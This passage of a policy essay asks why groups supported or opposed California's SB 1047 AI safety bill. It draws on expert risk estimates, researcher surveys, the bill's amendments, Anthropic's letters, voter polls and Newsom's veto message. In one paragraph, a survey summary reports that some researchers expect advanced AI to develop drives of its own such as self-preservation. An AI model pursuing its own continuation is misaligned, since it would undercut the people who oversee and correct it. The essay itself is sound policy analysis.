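The professors' warning against blindly trusting companies comes from Bengio and colleagues' letter asking for the bill to become law. When promoting that letter, Bengio told TIME he worried that companies would not solve the problem alone while "locked in their race for market share". OpenAI's preference for federal expertise comes from its letter against the bill. Under the stricter rule, Leike is the only researcher who clearly remains. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he publicly complained that it had put products ahead of safety. Economic Security California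 Action was an established critic of corporate power, but its complaint in the table comes from a letter supporting the bill.

Hendrycks's case shows how hard it can be to score trust. He said that most companies were already doing safety tests under President Biden's executive order, which sounds fairly trusting. But Goldman reports that he wanted a law because a future administration could cancel the order. That concern had little to do with trust in companies or in California's officials.

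SAG-AFTRA and Economic Security California Action are the strongest evidence for the trust explanation, because neither needed a high risk estimate to support the bill. Their silence about extinction is not a low estimate, so they do not count as misses for the risk explanation. Counting them as misses would reduce its score to 9 of 13. The same rule would also count the Flasher Barricade Association, which opposed the bill and had no known opinion about rogue AI, as a success for the risk explanation.

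According to Astral Codex Ten, a later open letter from the entertainment world showed more specific interest in existential risk. The table has no supporters with a documented low risk estimate. The actors whom Dean Ball described as dismissing catastrophe would qualify, but he didn't name them.

### What an estimate leaves out

The estimates in the table do not all measure the same thing. Hinton said in June 2024 that his own impression was a risk above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% because people he knew thought the risk was lower. Leike's range of 10–90% rules out very little. Bengio's 20% was for a "catastrophic" outcome, which need not mean extinction. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so his 20% was also a rough impression.

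Most of these figures also concern harms far worse than those the bill covered. Someone could share LeCun's view of extinction risk and still think a $500 million cyberattack on infrastructure was likely within ten years. That person would have had a good reason to support SB 1047, but their support would have counted in the table as evidence against the risk explanation.

Stated risk estimates match companies' positions on the bill poorly, partly because a company doesn't have a risk estimate in the sense that a person does. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, but he could not decide Google's lobbying position alone. Altman had more control over OpenAI, but he also had investors and competitors to consider. Some employees who signed the statement in Axios disagreed with their employers.

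People may also adjust their stated risk estimates to suit their politics, since an investor who dislikes regulation has a reason to put the risk at zero and a campaigner has a reason to put it higher. Russell, Leike and the company heads who signed the extinction statement had expressed their concern in 2023, before there was a bill to defend or attack. LeCun and Andreessen gave their figures in the spring of 2024, while the bill was in the legislature, but LeCun had already declined to sign the 2023 statement. These dates don't rule out a more general bias, because someone who has always disliked regulators may be quick to dismiss any danger that would call for regulation.

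### Surveys of AI experts

A better test would ask a large sample of experts how likely they think a catastrophe is, how far they trust companies and regulators, and whether they support a particular bill. The surveys of experts each measure only part of this. Bullock and colleagues came close to such a test with the American public. They asked whether people trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. These questions cover trust in developers' good faith and competence.

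*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and tended to think others overstated the danger. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation, and wanted more caution. The first group also knew less about AI safety research. These differences suggest that researchers' risk estimates depend heavily on what they think AI is. Field's published results don't include trust in institutions. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

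*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers that 4,260 researchers around the world gave in June and July 2024, at the height of the fight over SB 1047. Only about 3% named existential risk when asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI. This is compatible with the median estimate of 5% in the earlier survey, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

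More of the researchers named worries about who controls the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues labelled 3.9% of the answers as concern about concentrated power, 3.2% as concern about the profit motive and 2.1% as criticism of large technology companies. Together these make up at most 9.2% of the answers, since some may have received more than one label. Most respondents thought industry had too much influence over research priorities. Two thirds wanted the creators of AI systems held responsible for their effects, and most also wanted advanced models to be open source. According to the open-source objection to SB 1047, those last two goals conflicted, so the researchers' views on the bill could not have been inferred from their general distrust of industry.

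Some later estimates of the danger are much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They gave the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, including governments and regulators. Holding these groups responsible does not imply trusting them, since a person may think a company has a duty to prevent disasters precisely because they expect the company to neglect it.

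The best evidence on trust comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The survey ran between August and October 2024, a period that included the bill's passage and veto. Of the experts, 53% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 55%, according to eWeek, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Even so, 56% worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

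Since 53% and 56% add up to 109%, at least 9% of the experts both doubted the government's ability to regulate AI and worried more about too little regulation, and the true share may be much larger. Their distrust of regulators did not lead them to prefer weak rules, which counts against a simple version of the trust explanation. However, McClain and colleagues asked about the federal government, and some of these experts may have had more faith in California's.

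Trust in companies also depended on where the experts worked. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business. Company employees may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may be uncomfortable distrusting the people who pay them. Either way, the gap makes it harder to separate trust from commercial interest.

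## How positions moved when the bill was amended

Wiener amended SB 1047 so often between March and August 2024 that its history is a rough natural experiment. Opinions about the danger of AI probably changed little in those five months, while the power the bill gave state officials grew and then shrank. If positions depended on trust in regulators, some opponents should have softened once the regulators had less power, whereas positions based only on opinions about the danger should hardly have moved.

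It is hard to tell whether positions moved because the amendments limited the state's power or because they lowered compliance costs. Most of the amendments that limited the state also made the bill cheaper to comply with, and the biggest ones were made together in August. But the earlier versions changed costs and state power in different proportions, so going through them in order is still useful.

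### March: a new office and a sworn prediction

In the 20 March version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, the main regulator was the Frontier Model Division, a new office inside California's Department of Technology. It would have issued safety standards, reviewed developers' annual certificates, accredited outside bodies to check developers, and advised the Attorney General on who might be breaking the law. Most developers would have had to implement all of its guidance, so they were being asked to accept rules before the rules had been written or the office had been set up.

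A developer could avoid most of the duties through what the March text called a "positive safety determination" and later versions called a "limited duty exemption". Before training a model, the developer had to declare under penalty of perjury that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that would make one of the disasters the bill covered much easier to cause. The declaration had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes others might make to the model after training. The bill excused an honest mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other duties.

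According to the committee staff's summary of the text, the state could also have fined a company without any harm or imminent threat to public safety, whereas damages and shutdown orders required one or the other. A company that skipped a required test on a model that cost $200 million to develop, excluding wages, could have been fined up to $20 million even if the model had hurt nobody.

### June: fewer models, then a stronger regulator

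The 5 June text, which LegiPlex reproduces, mainly narrowed the bill's reach. The March version had covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Since training methods keep improving, fairly cheap models could eventually have qualified. Wiener dropped that test and added the $100 million cost threshold. He also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance", and the new text specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, he still called the bill a "work in progress".

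These changes come closest to showing how cost alone affected positions, because they spared many companies while leaving the Division, the perjury clause and the early fines in place. They did not visibly win over any opponents. The list of registered opponents more than doubled between April and mid-June, but the bill was also becoming better known, and some of those groups may have written before they saw the new text. Most of the trade associations on the list had no members who would ever train a covered model, so a higher threshold gave them little reason to change their minds.

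Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to tighten the bill by abolishing the limited duty exemption and letting the Division reset the computing thresholds every year from 2027. From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a model. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing on 18 June, which CalMatters transcribed.

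The exemption had depended on a company's own judgement that its model was harmless, so removing it reflected less trust in companies. Removing it also spared companies the riskiest of the sworn statements, so a nervous developer might have welcomed the change.

The committee moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed one. The Division would also have had to consult an advisory committee on open-source AI.

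The amendment gave open-source developers, who most feared the regulator, a say in running it through one of the Board's five seats. This doesn't seem to have reassured them. Andrew Ng thought the Board would attract lobbyists, and Jeremy Howard continued to oppose the bill. One member couldn't win a vote alone, and the governor would have chosen who represented open source, so developers who distrusted officials had little reason to trust that representative.

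The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and a new text appeared the next day. The new text kept the Division, the perjury clause and the fines that could apply even when no harm had occurred. The public dispute grew angrier, and Wiener accused two investors of dishonesty. One of them, Andreessen Horowitz, told him on 2 August that it opposed the bill "as currently drafted". The wording allowed for a change of position, but the firm never announced one.

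### Anthropic's terms in July

Anthropic is the most useful case because it wrote at length before and after the August changes. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if she and Wiener changed it. Like the bill's supporters, it saw a strong likelihood that AI systems would soon be capable of catastrophic harm, and it did not think the private sector had adequate incentives to manage the risk.

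Anthropic objected mainly to the state telling companies what to do before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and cited its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing a safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic warned that a state agency with no experience of building the models it would regulate might "simply be wrong" about what prevented a catastrophe, and companies would then have to follow bad rules.

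Anthropic also called it reasonable to worry that the Division, "depending on its opinions or political agenda", might harm start-ups and independent developers. That is a doubt about the Division's good faith as well as its competence, and about as direct a statement of distrust in regulators as any company made. However, Anthropic attributed the worry to "many stakeholders" and did not quite adopt it as its own.

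Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but they would decide what went into it. If a defect in the plan then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses it, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent the misuse, whereas an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse.

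Anthropic's proposal relies on courts and the threat of financial ruin, where the July bill relied on officials. The state would judge a company's precautions after a disaster, when the evidence is better but the harm has already been done. The threat works badly against a small company with few assets, or one whose managers don't believe in the danger. Anthropic thought honest sceptics would like being free to ignore a risk they didn't believe in "at their own peril", but ignoring it could also harm other people.

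### What changed in August

On 15 August the committee passed the bill 11–3 with a long list of amendments, according to FastDemocracy. Nathan Calvin explained the reasons for each amendment in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, so he presented the changes as improvements. The bill's 22 August text, on LegiPlex, confirms the main amendments.

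| | March | Late June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would write the state's guidance | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member Board | Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board |
| Standard for developers | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Exemption from most duties | Yes, by sworn declaration | No | No |
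| Perjury clause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fines without harm or imminent danger | Yes | Yes | No |

The August amendments changed the developer's duty from providing "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk to taking "reasonable care" in its own conduct. A company could run every sensible test and still be unable to vouch for what its model might do after strangers had altered it. That company would have had a much better defence under the amended bill.

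Tech Policy Press described the removal of the perjury clause as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones. Calvin said that the bill created no new crime, but that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied. An executive who knowingly lied to the Attorney General would therefore still have been taking a risk.

The state kept some of the Division's powers. The Government Operations Agency took over responsibility for the thresholds, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors. The auditor rules, previously advisory, became binding. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin argued that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the power would seldom have been used lightly.

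### Anthropic's answer in August

In a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway" between the company's proposal and the old text, and that the "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Amodei added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

The company listed three benefits. Every large developer would have to adopt a safety plan and be truthful about it, which some still had not done. Liability would depend partly on how good the plan was, which would reward companies for making it work. Companies would also have a reason to invest in the science of preventing catastrophes, not only in more capable models. The company expected the cost of complying to be manageable for a developer like itself.

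Comparing what Anthropic had asked for with the final text gives some idea of which changes mattered:

| Anthropic's request in July | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave several powers to another agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Limited fines, but kept injunctions |
| Remove the perjury clause | Removed it |
| Count the quality of the safety plan when judging reasonable care | Did so |
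| Drop the rule on uniform prices | Dropped it |
| Let the state raise the computing threshold but not lower it | Let it do either |
| Drop the catch-all clause on "other grave harms" | Kept it |
| Drop customer checks by computing companies | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Kept them broad |

Wiener mostly granted requests to limit what officials could do to a company before a disaster, but mostly refused those that would have spared companies paperwork and legal trouble. The final version even moved the start of audits up to 2026, from 2028 in the June version. Anthropic still moved toward supporting the bill, which suggests that it worried more about the state's power than about the cost of complying.

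Anthropic's remaining worries were about how officials would use the law. It called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach", and it feared that badly written audit rules would draw auditors away from the central safety questions. But it thought these burdens would be manageable if the executive branch was judicious, and it was now willing to accept the risk that it would not be. It also urged the government not to use the bill for unrelated purposes.

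Anthropic may have moved for other reasons. The uniform pricing rule would have forced it to publish a single price schedule for access to its models, so the rule's removal was a commercial gain. Wiener kept the customer checks, but Anthropic may not have minded much because companies that run large computing clusters would have had to do them. A company that gets about half the changes it asked for is also under some pressure to be gracious. Because the amendments removed the Division, the perjury clause, the early fines and the pricing rule all at once, nobody can say which of these removals Anthropic would have made concessions to get.

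Even the part of Anthropic's objection that concerned the state looks more like a complaint about timing than simple distrust. Anthropic told Newsom that detailed rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew which precautions worked. Someone who thinks regulators are incompetent or ill-intentioned doesn't usually expect to want more from them so soon. A complaint about timing fits the explanation based on the bill's design. A year later, when it endorsed a narrower California bill, Anthropic still criticized SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates."

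The two letters show fairly clearly that a company can change its position on a bill without changing its view of the danger. In July Anthropic expected catastrophic abilities in the near future, and in August it said serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. The August estimate is more specific but doesn't obviously express more alarm, and it can't explain why Anthropic's position changed in four weeks.

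### Supporters who accepted a weaker bill

Weakening a bill should lose it some support among people who distrust companies. Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill had been weakened after Anthropic's suggestions. The two former OpenAI employees who wrote to Newsom disliked some of the same changes but still supported the bill, presumably because the alternative was no law.

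Wiener removed the rule on uniform prices after start-ups and larger companies complained. The rule was one of Economic Security California Action's two main interests in the bill, and the group had defended it in April. Yet in the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), published on 28 August, its director, Teri Olle, called the Assembly vote "a watershed moment". The bill still included CalCompute, the group's other main interest. The group's continued support fits distrust of large companies, but a sponsor that has spent months on a bill rarely abandons it in the last week, however it has been amended.

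Elon Musk announced his support on 26 August, after the amendments. He had not publicly opposed the earlier versions, so there is no reason to think the amendments changed his position.

### Opponents who stayed where they were

OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill on 21 August, the same day Anthropic sent its letter. Both companies were judging the amended text, and both accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous. Removing a state office could not satisfy OpenAI, because it wanted federal agencies to regulate advanced AI. OpenAI had not taken a public position before, so it is unclear from its letter whether the amendments softened its view.

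On 19 August, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo thanked Wiener and the Assembly for adding flexibility and clarity to the bill, but said that "substantial problems" remained in its basic structure. Their response is unsurprising, since they thought the danger speculative and the available tests immature, and rearranging state offices would not have addressed either objection.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies gave the amendments much less credit. On 23 August they told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. They conceded that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but did not mention that the amendments had also removed the Division and stopped the state from fining a company without harm or imminent danger. Earlier that month the Chamber had attacked the Division as a completely new regulatory body. If that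 was an important reason for opposing the bill, the Chamber should have acknowledged the Division's removal.

The coalition doesn't seem to have followed the drafting very closely. Its floor alert quoted a rule that computing companies must assess whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model. That was the wording in March and on 5 June, but the committee's June version had already changed it to "train", and the text before the legislators who received the alert also said "train". An opponent who keeps objecting to clauses after they have been removed probably dislikes the bill as a whole. The reason may be a general distrust of regulation, but it may equally be a wish to avoid liability, which the amendments reduced but did not remove.

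The fine-tuning threshold, which Wiener changed repeatedly, is the best test of whether open-source critics moved in response to amendments. From 5 June, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a copy of the original if the extra training used more than 25% of the original computing. Later that month the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which the Division could change from 2027. In August Wiener added the $10 million minimum, which agencies could adjust only for inflation. Anthropic had suggested the greater of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, which would have been $50 million for a $500 million model.

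The fixed minimum took a decision away from regulators whom Howard and Ng had said they did not trust. Neither endorsed it, though it should have won them over if fear of those regulators was their main reason for opposing the bill. Fei-Fei Li did not endorse it either, and LeCun and the other academics who asked for a veto were still adding signatures in September, when the text was final. The most likely reason is that the minimum protected people who alter models, while the critics were worried about the companies that publish them.

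## What polls found about voters' support and trust

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 at least eight times between May and September 2024. Seven of the polls found large majorities or clear leads for the bill, and one, which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted, found more opponents than supporters. Few respondents probably knew much about the bill beforehand, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

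### Eight polls

Supporters most often quoted a figure of 77%, which comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm's memo doesn't name a client. After the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition, although the respondents had only approved of a paragraph in a survey.

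The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI, ran three polls. The first, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), was in July. The second, reported in *Poll*, tested the changes that Anthropic wanted and was in August. Critics complained about the wording of AIPI's earlier polls, so it wrote the third with Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

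The poll that went against the bill came from the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) doesn't name a client for the poll. The journalist Garrison Lovely treated the poll as the Chamber's own. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (Lovely, 2024) reported that the Chamber got the result into a Politico newsletter before publishing the questions.

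One of the bill's sponsors paid the polling firm YouGov for a national survey, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) gives the questions and results. Researchers at three California universities also asked about the bill, and neither its supporters nor its opponents are known to have paid them. Hetrick's *Poll* (2024) gives their results.

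The last column below leaves out people who were neutral or unsure, because the pollsters offered different ways to avoid taking a side.

| Dates in 2024 | Poll | Sample | For | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters | 77% | Not given | Unknown |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% | 72% |
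| 9–12 August | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| 11–13 September | YouGov (Economic Security Project Action) | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Ball | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% | 71% |
| 12–25 September | Three universities (Hetrick) | 1,685 likely voters | 57% | 15% | 79% |

For the eighth poll, the Latino Community Foundation (2024), which supported the bill, interviewed only Latino voters. Economic Security Project Action reported that 75% of the 902 respondents were in favour.

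### How the descriptions differed

The YouGov question copied the Binder description almost word for word. Four descriptions therefore cover five of the polls:

| | David Binder Research and YouGov | AIPI, July | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | AIPI with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Test for safety and add "reasonable safeguards" | Test, and pay if carelessness leads to catastrophe | Obey "orders from state bureaucrats" | Adopt safety protocols, hold audits, certify compliance |
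| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | Nobody named | A "new California state regulatory agency" | A new state board and the Attorney General |
| Dangers mentioned | Attacks on finance and the power grid, biological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| Case against | None | Red tape, lost innovation, harm to small and open-source developers | Huge fines for small start-ups, companies and jobs leaving | Power concentrated in a few companies, harm to open source |

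The Binder poll's description of the bill is roughly accurate but one-sided. It left out the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and fines for companies that had harmed nobody, all of which were still in the bill in May. It also called the safeguards reasonable, which made them hard to object to.

Bold Decision's description was worse. The bill still included a new state office when the firm asked its question, but the cost threshold meant that the threatened fines would hardly ever have applied to a "small" start-up. The question included no reason to support the law. Just before asking it, the firm told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

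Bold Decision ran a real survey with a loaded question. It interviewed about a thousand people and reported their answers. Lovely called it a push poll, but strictly that term means a campaign message disguised as a survey and sent to as many voters as possible, with little interest in their answers.

Support was about 50 points lower in Bold Decision's poll than in Binder's. Question wording probably explains most of the gap, but the firms also polled different people almost three months apart, and Bold Decision offered a neutral answer, which 26% chose.

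The two AIPI polls that gave voters both sides' arguments found similar support for the bill, at 75% and 71% of those who took a side, so letting an opponent help write the question made little difference. The universities' poll also found high support, at 79%, although Hetrick describes the bill only as requiring developers to adopt safety measures. Most Californians seem to have liked the idea of the bill even after hearing a short case against it. But their opinions were not very firm. In AIPI's July poll, 38% didn't know how their legislators should vote on it.

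### Rules, regulators and familiar names

Comparing answers from the same people gives better evidence about trust than comparing different polls, because the sample is the same. In July, AIPI asked respondents about parts of the bill separately. They supported requiring safety measures by 74% to 5%, but supported creating the Frontier Model Division to oversee companies by only 53% to 13%. Among Republicans, support was 66% for the safety measures and 36% for the Division, a gap of 30 points, compared with 15 points among Democrats.

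More of the lost support went to "not sure" than to opposition, and few people can have had a view on an office that didn't exist yet. The drop may therefore reflect uncertainty more than distrust of a new regulator, though it looks most like distrust among Republicans. A month later, 56% told AIPI that the Division should stay in the bill and 16% wanted it removed. In the same poll, 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred to hold companies liable afterwards, as Anthropic had proposed. Wiener dropped the Division ten days later, a concession to industry that few voters wanted.

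YouGov made a similar comparison by asking whether Newsom should sign the bill, then asking again after telling respondents that it would create a "publicly owned and operated" computing centre. Support for signing fell from 80% to 72% overall, and from 71% to 59% among Republicans. Some Republicans may have distrusted a government-run centre, and others may have worried about its cost.

The AIPI poll with Ball also tested how voters responded to names. When respondents weighed the two sides' arguments without names, 61% of Democrats agreed more with the supporters. The figure fell to 50% when AIPI listed prominent people and groups on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it. Among Republicans, it barely changed, from 46% to 47%. Democrats may have taken Pelosi's opposition, or Musk's support, as a reason to doubt the bill. This suggests that trust in particular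 people affects voters' answers, but the summary of the arguments also changed, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

### The missing breakdown

None of the pollsters published support for SB 1047 broken down by trust in companies or government, so the claim that trust decided people's positions is untested among voters.

David Binder Research came closest to testing whether support followed trust, because it asked about both the bill and the companies. It found that 66% of voters distrusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety, while 25% trusted them. But it published support only by party and by race, not by trust in the companies. If 66% distrusted the companies and 77% supported the bill, at least 43% did both. That overlap would exist even if trust had no effect on support, so it isn't evidence for the trust explanation.

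The published totals are not enough to compare support for the bill between people who trusted the companies and people who didn't. If the 23% who did not support the bill were all among the 25% who trusted the companies, support in that group was only 8%. If none of them were, support in that group was 100%.

Bullock and colleagues did relate trust to support for regulating AI in general, but nobody seems to have repeated their analysis for this bill.

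### Trust in companies and government since the veto

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 measure trust better, but they can't substitute for 2024 data, because Donald Trump's return to the White House changed what people were asked to trust. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

TechEquity surveyed 1,400 adults in spring 2025 for *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025). Only 35% trusted the state government to control AI, while 59% did not. For the federal government, the figures were 32% and 64%. Still, 70% wanted strong laws. The *California AI Compass*, a longer account of the same survey, reports that 18% chose the alternative, which was to trust companies to innovate responsibly without government interference.

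That summer, the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of 1,601 Californians did not trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protect their personal data. The Carnegie Endowment reports that 77% in the same survey agreed that the government should make companies test their most advanced systems and explain how they would prevent harm. Those were the central duties in SB 1047. Yet only 38% put chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest worries about AI, compared with 72% for privacy, so many Californians evidently supported these duties without thinking much about catastrophe.

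*California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025) reports a poll of 1,445 California voters by two research centres at UC Berkeley. In the poll, 58% of Republicans trusted technology companies to make good decisions about AI policy, compared with 43% of Democrats. Republicans trusted the federal government about as much as the companies, at 59%, while Democrats were much more likely to trust the state government. Neither political party and neither level of government had the trust of half of all voters.

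In national polls, trust in companies depends heavily on what people are trusting them to do. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, 12% of likely voters trusted AI companies to put enough weight on safety, and 70% did not. But Fathom (2025) found that 50% trusted technology companies to govern AI, compared with 35% for the federal government and 56% for independent experts.

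Demand for more regulation is steadier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Even in a Republican-held California district, 56% of respondents opposed their congressman's efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies.

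Pollsters' questions also affected people's answers about federal and state regulation. In Bold Decision's poll, 51% preferred federal AI policy and 25% preferred state policy. When AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, 47% said yes and 34% wanted only federal rules. Neither question let people choose both. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73% of voters nationwide chose both when given that option in 2025.

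### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

In TechEquity's survey, at least 29% of Californians must have both distrusted the state to control AI and wanted strong laws. These views seem compatible unless distrusting regulators means fearing that they will do too much.

People in TechEquity's focus groups mostly feared that the industry would capture the regulator. One worried that corporations and their lobbyists "will control whatever commission we set up". Others wanted legislators kept away from the industry's money. Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce also doubted the state, but they expected burdensome rules and vague liability. Under the weighing rule in the first section, capture makes the bill less useful, so someone who fears it may well ask for a stricter law, while someone who fears overreach, which makes the bill more harmful, may well want no law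 at all.

People can distrust the state but distrust companies even more, and many who do would prefer a mediocre regulator to none. Demand Progress found that this was true even of many voters who dislike regulation. In its polling, 61% of Republicans worried that the government would regulate business in general too much, but 62% worried that it would regulate AI too little.

The *California AI Compass* sorted respondents into five groups by their attitudes, which gives a rough idea of how worry and faith in government combine:

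| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI's future | Think government can fix problems | Want strong laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 96% | 55% | 82% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 75% | 67% | 81% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | At most 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 63% | 58% | 69% |
| Market Optimists | 14% | 18% | Not given | 48% |

The most worried group was the keenest on strong laws, even though it had the least faith in government of the four groups with a reported figure. This suggests that people don't have to trust the government to support regulation. But trust in government seems to matter most among people who aren't very worried. Hopeful Regulators and Market Optimists were both excited about AI and had similar jobs and backgrounds, but their support for strong laws differed by 22 points. Hopeful Regulators had the most faith in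 government, and Market Optimists were the least willing to give it a role.

The researchers built these groups partly from attitudes like the ones in the table, so some of the pattern comes from how the groups were defined. The worries were also mostly about jobs, privacy and inequality, and people who fear losing their jobs to AI may think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

### Voters and organised groups

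Voters' opinions do little to explain why organisations supported or opposed the bill. AIPI's *New Poll* reported that Californians who worked in the technology industry supported it by 64% to 17% in July, while the industry's main trade associations opposed it. Many of those workers did not work with AI models, and they were all answering for themselves rather than for their employers.

In 2025 the Berkeley researchers polled 512 "policy influencers", subscribers to a professional news service, as well as voters. Daily Caller News Foundation's *California Voters Are Straying From Their Dem Leaders, Poll Finds* reported steep differences between the two groups on AI and other subjects. People who follow policy for a living still differ from organisations, which have lawyers to read the clauses, members to satisfy and money at stake. Google could estimate the cost of an audit or a lawsuit,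 while Bold Decision gave the voters it polled only three short paragraphs about the bill, all against it.

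## The reasoning of Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, shortly before his deadline. The legislature could have overridden him with two-thirds majorities in both houses, but the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* noted that this would have been unusual. The bill had won 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the number needed for an override, so his decision was effectively final. He explained it in a short message to the Senate, and his arguments differ in some surprising ways from those opponents had sent him.

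### What he conceded

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill and answered Newsom's message line by line, found this hard to reconcile with a veto, because the bill mainly required companies to write, publish and follow safety protocols.

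Newsom also rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He wrote "I disagree" in response to people who saw no problem to solve, or who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it rested on evidence. He therefore disagreed with one of the main reasons OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Zoe Lofgren gave for wanting a veto, which was that the federal government should take the lead.

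### Choosing models by size and cost

Newsom's first objection was to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He asked whether the law should go by the cost and computing needed to train a model, or by "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so.

Newsom had a point about small models, because a company might spend a few million dollars training a model only on data about viruses, far below the bill's $100 million threshold, which regulators could not have lowered. Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Newsom's warning prescient because developers were already giving small models some of the abilities of large ones through distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's outputs.

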